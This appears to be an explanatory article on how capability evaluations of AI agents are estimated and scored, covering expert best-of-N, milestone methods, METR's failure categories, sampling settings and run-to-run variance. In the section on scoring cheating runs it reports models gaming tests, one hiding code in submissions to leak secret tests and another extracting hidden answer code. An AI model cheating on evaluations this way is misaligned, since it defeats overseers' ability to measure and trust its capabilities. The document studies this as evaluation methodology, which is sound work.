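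For example, one expert oversees a task twice and charges 6 and 8 bits, and another charges 11 and 13. The two experts differ by 5 bits on average, a factor of 32 in probability, while each expert's own two results differ by only 2 bits. The agent's unaided success rate is 1/4, equivalent to 2 bits, so even the closest estimate, 6 bits, gives a probability 16 times too low. Some of that error may come from the minimum charge and some from a standard that both experts set too high, but comparing the four results would not reveal either source of error.

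Some of the 2-bit difference between an expert's two runs comes from the agent, which makes different proposals each time. To isolate the expert's inconsistency, the evaluator can show the expert an old list again after a few days and see whether the choice changes. Averaging more runs by the same expert reduces the effect of inconsistency, and adding experts reduces the effect of disagreement. Neither removes an error that all the experts make, and a panel or an automated judge can make the same error.

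Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a small example of how a common cause can make calculations that treat attempts as independent wrong. If one hidden event with probability r determines whether all of an agent's attempts succeed, the agent passes two milestones in two attempts with probability r, not r². When r is 0.1, that is 10% instead of 1%. Their example concerns the agent's attempts, but a similar dependence arises when one person oversees every assisted run. If that person has misunderstood the task, three runs may provide little more evidence about the agent than one.

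### What researchers have measured

Højmark and colleagues describe dependence on the overseeing expert as a weakness of expert best-of-N and expect it to make results hard to reproduce. They did not compare experts or give confidence intervals for the method's estimates. No published study appears to have used this method with several experts overseeing the same agent tasks. Theoretical arguments and the arithmetic of the formula give reason to expect that results depend on the expert, but the size of the effect is unknown.

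Research on data analysis suggests that differences in judgement can matter more than random variation. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents with opposing prior beliefs analysed the same dataset, and their choices of method were reviewed. On one question, the interval covering their results was about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. This is only an analogy for expert oversight, since AI agents produced the spread and none of them was overseeing another agent.

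*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, provides closer evidence. It tested five language models on 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. Each model worked both alone and with a participant who could answer its questions, comment on its work and approve or veto its actions. Another language model, GPT-4.1 by default, simulated the human participant.

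With a participant's help, agents completed up to 65.4% of the tasks they had failed alone. That figure comes from GPT-4.1 on 30 research tasks. It failed 26 of them alone and completed 17 of those with help, but with help it also failed one task it had solved alone. GPT-4.1's average recovery rate across all six domains was 28.1%, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered only 0.5%.

These recovery rates may overstate the value of help. By default, Wu and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so the agent might have completed some of the failed tasks on a second unaided attempt. In the customer service tasks, the simulated customer also had information that the agent needed but could not ask for when unaided, so recovery on those tasks partly reflects access to that information.

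Wu and colleagues tested whether the kind of collaborator matters by giving the simulated participants three personas in each domain, while keeping the tasks, the agent, and the participant's private information and permissions the same. The table compares the gap between the best and worst personas' success rates with the average gap that chance alone would produce if all three were equally effective. The chance figures assume independent results at GPT-4.1's usual success rate, and they are probably too high because all three personas worked on the same tasks.

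| Domain | Tasks | Personas | Gap (points) | Gap from chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 27 | collaborator, hard bargainer, compromiser | 63.0 | 15 |
| Research | 30 | sceptic, hurried synthesiser, domain expert | 33.4 | 15 |
| Coding | 115 | novice, senior reviewer, impatient "speed hacker" | 21.8 | 8 |
| Airline | 31 | budget traveller, business traveller, anxious first-timer | 6.5 | 9 |
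| Retail | 94 | budget shopper, brand-loyal shopper, impulse buyer | 3.7 | 9 |
| Telecom | 100 | frustrated novice, power user, privacy-conscious customer | 2.6 | 5 |

The gaps in bargaining, research and coding are too large to be mainly chance, but those in the three customer service domains could be. Bargaining is a poor guide to expert oversight because the participant's willingness to reach an agreement is part of the task. Coding is a better guide, and the gap there is about 25 of the 115 tasks.

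In coding and research, the participant's share of all the steps varied by only 0.01 between personas, so the amount of participation does not explain the difference in success. An evaluator who measured only how much help the agent received would have missed most of what distinguished the collaborators.

More help did not always improve the result. In a further test on coding and research, the participant volunteered relevant information at a fixed point. GPT-4.1 then solved 27 tasks that it had failed in ordinary collaboration, but failed 13 that it had solved. A language model reviewed those 13 failures and attributed seven to help that came too early and six to redundant or distracting information. As with the recovery rates, some of these changes could be random.

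Wu and colleagues also varied the model that played the participant on a subset of 60 tasks. The agent, GPT-4.1, solved 9 of them alone, 16 with another copy of GPT-4.1 as the participant, and 24 with DeepSeek-V3 as the participant. All four simulated participants improved the result, but chance could account for most of the differences between them, since a gap of eight tasks is not unusual when four participants are compared on only 60 tasks.

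The size of these effects may not carry over to real experts. Wu and colleagues had four people check whether 79 of the scenarios were realistic and workable, but not whether the simulated participants behaved like people. The personas also differed by design, whereas experts in a capability test would have similar qualifications and follow the same instruction. The participants could also explain things to the agent, while an expert in best-of-N can only choose from a list. The 21.8-point gap in coding is therefore evidence that the collaborator can matter a good deal, but not an estimate of how much two engineers' results would differ when overseeing the same agent.

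## Prepared starting states, repaired runs and interventions

Expert best-of-N accounts only for the expert's choices. It does not account for prepared starting states, repairs or other interventions, so how much these distort an estimate depends on how evaluators adjust for them when counting successes and failures.

### Multiplying milestone rates

The milestone method allows for the help by multiplying the rates at which the agent reaches each milestone from a prepared state. The estimated success rate for the whole task is

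P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(last, given the one before).

An agent that starts after the first milestone skips an obstacle, but the first factor in the product already reflects how often the agent would get past that obstacle alone. The product is right on average if every successful run passes the milestones in this order and the prepared states match those the agent reaches by itself.

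The milestone method lowers the variance of the estimate. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each once in 20 tries, so its success rate for the whole task is 1 in 400. Of 100 complete runs, only about five reach the second milestone. The milestone method runs the agent 100 times on each milestone with similar total compute, because each run covers only part of the task. In ten million simulated repetitions of the two designs, the variance of the complete-run estimate was 9.5 times that of the milestone estimate.

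An exact formula gives nearly the same answer. If the agent passes milestone i with probability pᵢ and each milestone gets N independent runs, the variance of the product, divided by the square of the true rate, is

(1 + a₁/N)(1 + a₂/N)…(1 + aₙ/N) − 1, where aᵢ = 1/pᵢ − 1.

With two milestones at 1/20 and 100 runs each, this is 1.19² − 1, or 0.416. Complete runs have a single factor with a = 399, which gives 3.99, about 9.6 times as much. The square root of either figure is the standard error as a share of the true rate. The table shows this standard error for the same task, with a true rate of 1 in 400, divided into an increasing number of equally hard milestones.

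| Number of milestones | Standard error as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (complete runs) | 200% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 16 | 27% |

Højmark and colleagues prove that dividing a task into milestones never increases the variance. Their proof uses an approximate formula that omits some small terms, but the result also holds for the exact formula. Most of the gain comes from the first few divisions.

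Engineers use a similar method, subset simulation, to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. Like the milestone method, it breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones, but it generates the intermediate states with a random procedure designed to produce each state as often as the real process would. The milestone method has no such procedure, so both human-written states and copies of the agent's own runs can be unrepresentative.

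### Ten tasks under two grading rules

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on the same ten tasks they used for expert best-of-N, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. The agent had to submit an answer at each milestone. To prepare a starting state for the next milestone, they randomly picked a run that had passed the previous milestone and let the agent continue it, with the full record and however many messages it had left.

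They then graded every complete run in two ways. Under the required-order rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer for every milestone, in the right order, and the right final answer. Under the final-answer rule, only the final answer had to be right.

| Task | Success rate, required order | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of estimate (97.5%) | Success rate, final answer only |
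|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double then double | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% |
| Food sales | 73% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 95% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 91% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 79% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 76% |
| Secret santa | 38% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 48% |
| Debugging program | 30% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 40% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 29% |
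| Marathon pace | 20% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 25% |
| Agent script | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |

When runs had to follow the milestones, the estimates fitted well, and only "Agent script" had a success rate outside its 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten success rates were above their intervals and the other three were within them.

Two of those seven misses are weak evidence. The agent's success rates on "Collatz sequence" and "Marathon pace" were less than two percentage points above their upper limits, and a rate measured from 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. Chance can't explain the misses on "Scavenger hunt" and "Freon volume", where the success rates were 31 and 26 points above their upper limits.

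Because both rules applied to the same runs, the table also shows where the error came from. On "Scavenger hunt", the agent reached the right final answer in 79 runs but submitted a complete set of correct milestones in only 46 of them. The other 33 runs account for most of the 40-point gap between the milestone estimate and the final-answer rate. The remaining seven points come from chance and the prepared states.

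The tasks favoured the method. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each part depends on the result of the one before, and they told the agent when to submit its intermediate answers. A dangerous real-world task would have no such instructions, and only whether the agent got the result would matter.

### Routes around a milestone

A task can succeed without the milestone if there is another way to the goal. Let m be the probability that the agent passes the milestone, s its chance of completing the task afterwards, and r its chance of completing the task without ever passing the milestone. The true success rate is

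ms + (1 − m)r,

but the milestone method estimates only ms. The missing part grows as the milestone gets harder, because more runs then fail to pass it and have to find another way.

One of the ten tasks had a step with twelve possible answers, one of them correct, so an agent that had failed everything before it could still guess correctly one time in twelve. Suppose an agent passes the earlier milestone in 1% of runs, and half of the runs with the correct answer finish the task. The milestone estimate is then 0.5%. But a run that fails the milestone still has a 1/24 chance of guessing the answer and finishing, so the true rate is about 4.6%, roughly nine times the estimate. If the agent passed the milestone in 90% of runs, guessing would raise the rate only from 45% to 45.4%.

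Evaluators use the milestone method on tasks where every complete run has failed, and such tasks are likely to contain at least one very hard milestone. Even an unlikely route that avoids that milestone can then account for most of the agent's real chance of success.

Some alternative routes take the same steps in a different order. DeepMind's "Build product" task required the agent to sign up for an online data service before installing Flask, a program for building websites, although either order would have worked. In other cases, the agent does the work without showing it. It may forget to submit an intermediate answer, use the wrong format, or correctly guess what a program would print without running it.

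The method works better on tasks with only one practical route. To create a Bitcoin wallet, for example, an agent downloads the software, creates the wallet and generates an address, and it is hard to imagine another order. But Højmark and colleagues expect predefined milestones to cover a smaller share of the possible solutions as tasks become more complex. Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing only milestones that every successful run must reach, such as having a password, but this leaves fewer milestones and reduces variance less.

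### The quality of the prepared state

The choice of prepared state can produce errors even when every successful run passes the milestones in order. In "Agent script", only 7 of 100 runs passed the first of the two milestones, and all seven left poorly written programs. Starting from copies of those seven runs, the agent rarely passed the second milestone. The estimate for the whole task was therefore 0.1%, but the agent succeeded in 1% of complete runs under the required-order rule.

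The researchers then reran the second milestone from a human-written solution, and the estimate rose to 4.3%. Both calculations used the same rate of about 7% for the first milestone, so the whole difference came from the second. The agent passed the second milestone in at most 1 or 2% of runs when it started from its own work, and in more than half when it started from the human-written solution.

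It is less clear which estimate was closer. The measured rate of 1% was a single success in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, a range that includes both estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of starting state changed the result about 40-fold, but not that the human-written state was worse than the copies.

Copies of the agent's own runs have an advantage in principle, because they come from the distribution of states the agent actually reaches. But when a milestone is hard, there are few successful runs to copy. Suppose one in ten of the agent's successful first solutions is clean, and the agent always passes the second milestone from a clean solution and never from any other. The correct rate for the second milestone is then 10%. But seven copied runs have a 48% chance of including no clean solution, in which case the estimate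 is zero. If they include one, the estimate is about 14%, and if they include two, about 29%. Running the agent more times from the same seven states would not reduce this error.

A human-written state avoids this shortage, and it is the only option if no run has passed the previous milestone. It can make the rest of the task easier, because the program is tidy and the record contains good work for the model to imitate. It can also make the task harder, because the agent has to work with a file layout or approach it would not have chosen. In early trials, human-written states biased some results upwards and others downwards.

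Whether a generous starting state is a fault depends on the purpose of the estimate. For a point estimate, the prepared state should be typical of the states the agent reaches alone. For an upper bound, the agent only needs to do at least as well from the prepared state as it would after any history of its own. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this condition the transport assumption. A clean human-written state may satisfy it but make a point estimate too high.

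This is a strong condition because it must hold "after any history". An agent may write a useful script during the first half of a task, or learn from an error message that one approach won't work. It could then do better in the second half than an agent that starts from a tidy state without either. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that runs from the prepared states don't test the assumption. Evaluators can at least find out how much the choice of starting state matters by running the same milestone from several states, as in the "Agent script" example.

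### METR's three kinds of failure

Evaluators who repair runs also have to decide which failures to count against the agent. METR's March 2024 guidelines divide failures into three kinds by how easily more work on the model or its software would remove them.

A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include a refusal on ethical grounds, a bug that cuts off the task's instructions, and an agent that stops to wait for a confirmation nobody is there to give. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or loses track of information from earlier in the run. A tradeoff has an easy fix on the current task that could cause trouble on others. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would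 help here but might lead to careless mistakes elsewhere.

The guidelines use two sets of tasks. Evaluators first improve the agent on a development set, where they try to remove all three kinds of failure. They then run it on a separate test set, where they correct spurious failures but leave any remaining real ones. They can either correct tradeoffs in the test as if they were spurious, or work on them only in the development set and leave any that appear in the test uncorrected.

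METR has good reason to be lenient, because a company that deploys a model, or a thief who steals it, could easily train away its refusals. A test in which the model refused would therefore understate the danger. The guidelines are meant to measure what the agent could do after moderate further work, without making evaluators do all of that work.

Evaluators can correct a spurious failure by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching the failure and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success. These methods can give very different results. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of ten runs, genuinely fails in four, and stops in the other four to wait for a confirmation. Without any correction, its success rate is 20%. If the evaluators fix the problem and repeat the four stopped runs, and these succeed as often as the other six did, the rate is about 33%. If they instead give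 the confirmation and half of the four runs go on to succeed, the rate is 40%. Counting all four as successes gives 60%.

The highest figure assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong. This is reasonable if the agent stopped just before submitting a finished answer, but not if it stopped at the second of twenty steps. Letting the run continue avoids the assumption, though the agent may infer from the evaluator's reply that its approach was right so far.

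### Sorting the failures

Evaluators must judge what kind of failure they are seeing. METR suggests that an attentive person without special knowledge of the task should be able to detect and correct a spurious failure of behaviour, and that the failure should appear several times, mostly in the same direction. If a model always assumes tasks are easier than they are, training could correct the habit, but a model that errs in both directions may be bad at judging difficulty.

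When an agent fails because it lacks knowledge, the failure is spurious if the same note in every task's instructions would supply that knowledge, such as today's date or an explanation of the tools. The failure is real if the agent needs a hint specific to the task. This distinction prevents evaluators from giving away solutions as repairs, but some cases are borderline. "Check that the output file exists before you submit" is sensible advice for any task, but it may also be the hint an agent needs to solve a particular one.

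An apparent software fault may be a real limitation of the agent. METR treats a browser that displays one particular website wrongly as such a limitation, because someone using the agent in the real world would encounter other unusual websites and could not fix the browser for all of them.

Misjudging a few runs can change the result substantially. In the example above, an evaluator who mistakes two of the four real failures for spurious ones and counts them as successes reports 80% instead of 60%. METR's *Resources*, a page that accompanies the guidelines, acknowledges that wrong classifications can make an estimate too high or too low and that correcting failures during a test may take a lot of work.

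METR proposed several checks. Evaluators should write down why the agent fell short in each test run that missed the best possible score, so that a third party can review how the failures were classified. They should look for suspicious patterns, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task, which may mean the instructions are ambiguous or a lucky guess can earn a high score. They should check that success rates fall smoothly from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. Evaluators should also apply the whole procedure to a familiar model and see whether the score is about what they expected.

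If removing or repeating runs significantly lowers the total score, METR regards this as evidence that the evaluators are gaming the test. This check makes sense for a company that wants its model to look harmless. An evaluator who wants to demonstrate a model's abilities would be tempted to raise the score instead, but there is no matching check for corrections that raise it too far.

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It stated in the guidelines that it had not yet completed an evaluation using this method. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or that they respond to further work as expected.

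### What METR does with faulty runs now

METR's more recent reports leave the main result largely uncorrected for spurious failures and give separate figures showing how much a correction would change it. The main result is a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long an agent can work independently, since agents usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do.

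In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. Its staff read many of the failed runs of an earlier version and found that some failures were genuine, while others came from unclear instructions or from tasks that required something the agent did not have. Dropping seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR published the higher figure as a check but kept 2 hours 42 minutes as its result.

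It also described this correction as "highly biased", because its staff had read only failed runs. Faulty tasks can also produce undeserved successes, so someone who checks only failures will find only reasons to raise the estimate. Dropping the same seven tasks raised the earlier GPT-5's horizon by about the same 28%, so the newer model's lead hardly changed.

Evaluators also need a rule for scoring undeserved successes. METR rescored apparent successes by hand as failures when the model had clearly cheated. Counting those attempts as successes would have raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. For this model, the choices about faulty tasks and cheating changed the estimate by less than half and kept it well within its 95% interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

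### How to score a run that cheated

The same choice mattered far more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) found more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. METR defined cheating as trying to score better by exploiting faults in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

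METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Implied result of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The agent would have failed |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The agent would have done as well as its remaining runs suggest |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given | The agent would have succeeded |

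The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, but the 95% interval under that rule, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates. An interval calculated under one scoring rule doesn't include uncertainty about whether that rule is right.

None of the three rules shows what the agent would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Scoring the attempt as a failure makes sense if the model cheated because it couldn't solve the task, and scoring it as a success makes sense if the model could have solved the task but cheating was quicker. Discarding the attempts avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the horizon, which is why the interval became so wide. Evaluators would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again to find out whether the agent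 could solve them without cheating.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and the largest was far beyond the range where it trusts its tasks. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also noted that the amount of cheating probably depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so another team could get a different mix of runs from the same model even before deciding how to score them.

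The case resembles a human-assisted estimate even though no person helped the agent. In both, a run contains a success that the evaluator can't fully credit to the ability being measured. The evaluator must guess what would have happened without the help, whether it came from an expert or from a flaw in the test.

### Interventions in everyday work

When people use agents for their own work, they help at moments that no evaluator has chosen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used coding agents between January and July 2026. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. Over half of the successful tasks in the 4 to 8 hour group involved at least one human intervention.

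This figure shows that people were often involved in successful work, but not how often the agents would have succeeded alone. Suppose 60 of 100 such tasks succeeded, 35 with an intervention and 25 without. The agents would have completed only 25 alone if every intervention was necessary, and all 60 if none was. Their unassisted success rate could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%, or higher if some interventions spoiled runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

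A high success rate among runs without interventions could reflect the researchers' choice of when to intervene rather than the agent's ability. People tend to step in when work is going badly, so the runs they leave alone are more likely to be easy ones or ones where the agent had already made good progress.

Interventions also vary widely. A researcher might supply the idea that solved the problem, approve a command, or change their mind about the colour of a chart. In OpenAI's figure, a task with one intervention counts the same as a task with twenty.

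The way OpenAI judged success may also have affected the share. OpenAI could include only tasks for which it found evidence of the outcome, and it excluded those the classifier was uncertain about. When a researcher intervenes and later writes that the program now works, the record contains clear evidence of success. The outcome may be harder to judge when an agent finishes a task and the researcher makes no further comment. If so, tasks with interventions would be overrepresented among the known successes.

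OpenAI presents the figure as evidence that its agents still need a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks. That is a reasonable reading for a company that wants to know how its researchers work with agents. To learn how the agents would do alone, OpenAI would have to randomly assign similar tasks to two groups, let people intervene in only one, and compare success rates.

Agents that need fewer interventions may still need as much help. METR expects that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take a person longer to sort out. If the number of corrections fell from ten to five but each took fifteen minutes instead of five, the total time would rise from 50 minutes to 75. METR's own tests can't measure how agents perform with this kind of support, because none of its tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person. If an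 agent reached a time horizon of three years, METR could not tell whether the agent would need the feedback that a human employee gets from a manager during a project of that length.

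## How sampling settings change the estimate

Before an assisted run, the evaluator has to choose several settings that affect the estimate even if the agent, the task and the expert stay the same. Some, such as the number of proposals and the temperature, determine what appears on the expert's list. Others limit the length of a response or a run.

### The number of proposals

The last proposal on the expert's list has the smallest factor, which is 1/110 with 10 proposals and 1/272 with 16. A shorter list is also more likely to contain nothing the expert can accept.

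Suppose a task has one step and 5% of the agent's actions at that step are acceptable, so the agent's true success rate is 5%. The table shows the average estimate when lists are in random order and a run fails if its list contains no acceptable action.

| N | Smallest factor | Chance of no acceptable proposal | Average estimate, failures as zero | Average estimate, failures left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
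| 1 | 1/2 | 95% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 1/20 | 81% | 3.9% | 20.9% |
| 10 | 1/110 | 60% | 4.3% | 10.7% |
| 16 | 1/272 | 44% | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 1/10,100 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

If failures count as zero, the estimate hardly changes once N reaches 10. If the evaluator excludes failures, as Højmark and colleagues did, the estimate for the same agent falls from 10.7% to 7.8% when N rises from 10 to 16. The estimate is higher at N = 10 because a run counts only if an acceptable proposal is among the first ten, where the factors are larger. With three such steps in a row, the estimates would be about ten times the true rate at N = 10 and four times at N = 16.

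A list of 100 would nearly remove this problem, but the expert might then have to read 3,000 proposals in a 30-step run. It would also make the sorting errors worse. In the earlier example, the agent writes the right command 10% of the time, and that command always goes to the top of the list. The mean factor then rises from 0.33 at N = 10 to 0.41 at N = 16, and approaches 0.5 for very long lists. If the right command is instead longer than the wrong ones and always goes to the bottom, the mean factor falls from 0.0067 at N = 10 to 0.0034 at N = 16. In both cases, a larger N moves the mean factor further from the true rate of 0.1.

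### Two published values of N

It is unclear how many proposals the expert saw in the ten-task test of 2024. Højmark and colleagues give N = 16 in their paper but N = 10 in their online account of the same test. Both versions report the same ten expert best-of-N estimates to three decimal places. The estimates don't show which number is right, because a proposal in one of the first ten positions could come from a list of either length.

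Another difference is that the software in the online account removes duplicate proposals before the expert sees the list, while the procedure in the paper has no such step. Another team would therefore have to guess two settings to repeat the test. A reader can't work out how much either setting would matter without knowing which proposals the expert chose and how many runs failed.

### Duplicates and sorting

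Removing duplicates can greatly change the estimate. Suppose 16 proposals are ranked from most to least probable, the first 12 are the same wrong command, and the 13th is the right one. The right command then has a factor of 1/182. With duplicates removed, it ranks second and has a factor of 1/6, about 30 times higher.

The duplicates also show how often the agent would take each action by itself. If a list contains 15 copies of a wrong command and one copy of the right one, the agent probably gets this step right much less often than if the list contains eight copies of each. Once the software removes the duplicates, both lists have two entries. If the wrong command is at the top of both, the right one gets a factor of 1/6 in each.

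The order of the proposals depends on how the software measures probability. Expert best-of-N uses joint probability, which favours short proposals. Suppose a right command has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, and a wrong command has five tokens, each with probability 0.7. Their joint probabilities are 0.12 and 0.17, so the wrong command comes first. Sorting by average probability per token would put the right command first and raise its factor from 1/6 to 1/2.

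### Temperature and top-p

A model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power of 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the model picks the most probable tokens less often.

For example, a step might depend on a single token with three options, which have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at a temperature of 1. If only the least likely option works, about 15% of lists of 16 proposals would include it. At a temperature of 2, its probability rises to 7.4% and it appears on 71% of lists. At 0.5, it appears on only 0.2% of lists.

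The higher temperature helps the expert find the rare action, but it also changes the agent. An unaided agent would get this step right 7.4% of the time at a temperature of 2, compared with 1% at a temperature of 1. The scoring formula doesn't multiply by the importance weight (0.01/0.074, or about 0.14) needed to recover the rate at a temperature of 1.

A high temperature also causes more mistakes. Suppose a command has 50 tokens and, at a temperature of 1, each right token has a probability of 99% and a single wrong alternative has 1%. The agent then writes the whole command correctly 61% of the time, but only 0.8% of the time at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the 16 proposals are nearly identical and the expert has almost no choice.

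Top-p is another setting that limits variety. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities sum to at least p and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.95, it would keep the first two options in the three-option example and discard the third, which is the only one that works. The agent could then never take the right action, and the expert could not find it at any value of N. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by setting top-p to 1, which keeps every token, and they used a temperature of 1.

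### Temperature in practice

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each model ten times per task at its recommended temperature and at temperature zero. The table shows the average success rates with R2E-Gym, one of the two kinds of agent software they used.

| Model | Recommended temperature | Success rate at that temperature | Success rate at zero |
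|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |

DeepSWE-preview solved far fewer problems at temperature zero. Temperature made little difference to Devstral-2, but the agent software mattered much more, and the model solved 63.5% of the problems with a simpler program called nano-agent. No expert was involved in any of these runs, so even the end-to-end success rate that an assisted estimate is meant to recover depends on the temperature and the software.

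Government institutes have studied the same settings together. After a pilot exercise, NIST, the American standards agency, reported that small differences in method, such as in temperature and output length limits, can have a large impact. In a third exercise in 2025, institutes deliberately varied the settings of agents on cybersecurity tasks. Britain and Australia ran these tests with the EU's AI Office, whose role the European Commission describes in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

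In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the institutes tested two openly released models, which they called Model E and Model F. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied the settings. On a set of 79 hacking puzzles, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 increased the number of distinct actions Model E tried by about 142% but lowered its average score by about 39%.

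Model F was much less sensitive to temperature than Model E. Seah and colleagues suggest this may be because Model F's tokens were sampled with a top-p of 0.95 and only from the 64 most probable, while Model E had neither restriction. This is plausible, but the models also differed in other ways. A direct test would run the same model with and without the restrictions.

The report's key findings and the web summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, seem to name the wrong model. Both name Model F as the one that got worse at high temperatures, but the statistical analysis, the success rates and the counts of actions all identify Model E. Someone who read only the summary would probably be wrong about which model needed a low temperature.

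Seah and colleagues recommend testing several sampling settings on a few tasks to find the best settings for each model. For a human-assisted estimate, evaluators should do this with unaided runs. If they choose the temperature that works best with an expert, they may pick one that gives the expert a varied list of options but makes the agent perform poorly by itself.

### Limits on responses and runs

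Højmark and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens in their unaided runs. An agent that needs 1,500 tokens to write a program has to split it between two responses. When the agent works alone, this uses one extra message, which matters only if the agent is close to the message limit. In expert best-of-N, the extra response adds a step, which at least halves the estimate.

If an evaluator leaves out failed runs, a longer message limit can lower the estimate even though it helps the agent. Suppose two of three assisted runs succeed in four steps, using the top proposal each time. Each step contributes a factor of 1/2, so the estimate for each run is 1/16, or 6.25%. The third run needs 40 steps. With a limit of 30 steps, it fails and is left out, so the average is 6.25%. With a limit of 60, it succeeds, but its 40 factors multiply to less than one in a trillion, and the average falls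 to 4.2%. Evaluators also need to say what the limit counts. A limit of 30 messages allows 30 actions if it covers only the agent's messages, but about 15 if it includes tool replies.

The same message limit affects assisted and unaided runs differently. An expert steers the agent away from dead ends, so an assisted run may finish in 10 steps, while the agent alone would need 40 and run out of messages. The scoring formula doesn't account for the time the expert saved.

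Recent models can make good use of much longer runs. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that the institute and the security company Irregular ran with far larger token budgets than usual. For about 8% of the institute's tasks, the agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. The institute warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to change a risk assessment.

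Larger budgets help more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that they raised scores on difficult maths and cybersecurity tests well above those at typical published budgets, but had much less effect on a health benchmark and two software engineering benchmarks. Reaching a limit also doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure. In the joint exercise, Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of hacking tasks, but doubling the limit produced almost no more successes because the model tended to repeat approaches that had already failed.

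### Repeating a test with the same settings

Two tests of the same model can give different results even with identical settings. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs across all their models, temperatures and agent software. When they repeated a single configuration ten times, with one run per task, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A new model that scores two points higher than an old one may therefore be no better.

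Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation between repetitions. In three of the six configurations at zero, the standard deviation between repetitions was above 1.5 points, and in all six it was at least as high as at the model's recommended temperature. In theory, the model should produce the same text every time at zero, but rounding differs slightly depending on how the computer divides up the calculations and which requests it processes together. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

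Once two runs differ by a single token, they can diverge further, because the model bases each new token on all the text so far. A different phrase can lead to a different command, whose output affects every later step. With DeepSWE-preview and nano-agent, the typical pair of runs first differed at token 5 when the temperature was 1, and at token 56 when it was 0.

In one case, Qwen3-32B had to change part of Django, a program for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, then worded their search plans slightly differently. The first run searched one specific file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues expect this effect to be larger in longer tasks, though they did not test that directly.

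These benchmark scores are averages over 500 tasks, which hides much of the variation on individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym would solve an estimated 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. On the other roughly 37% of tasks it would solve at least once, some attempts would fail. Human-assisted estimates usually come from a few runs on a single task, so they don't benefit from this averaging. For an agent that succeeds half the time, even the success rate from three unaided runs has a standard error of 29 percentage points.

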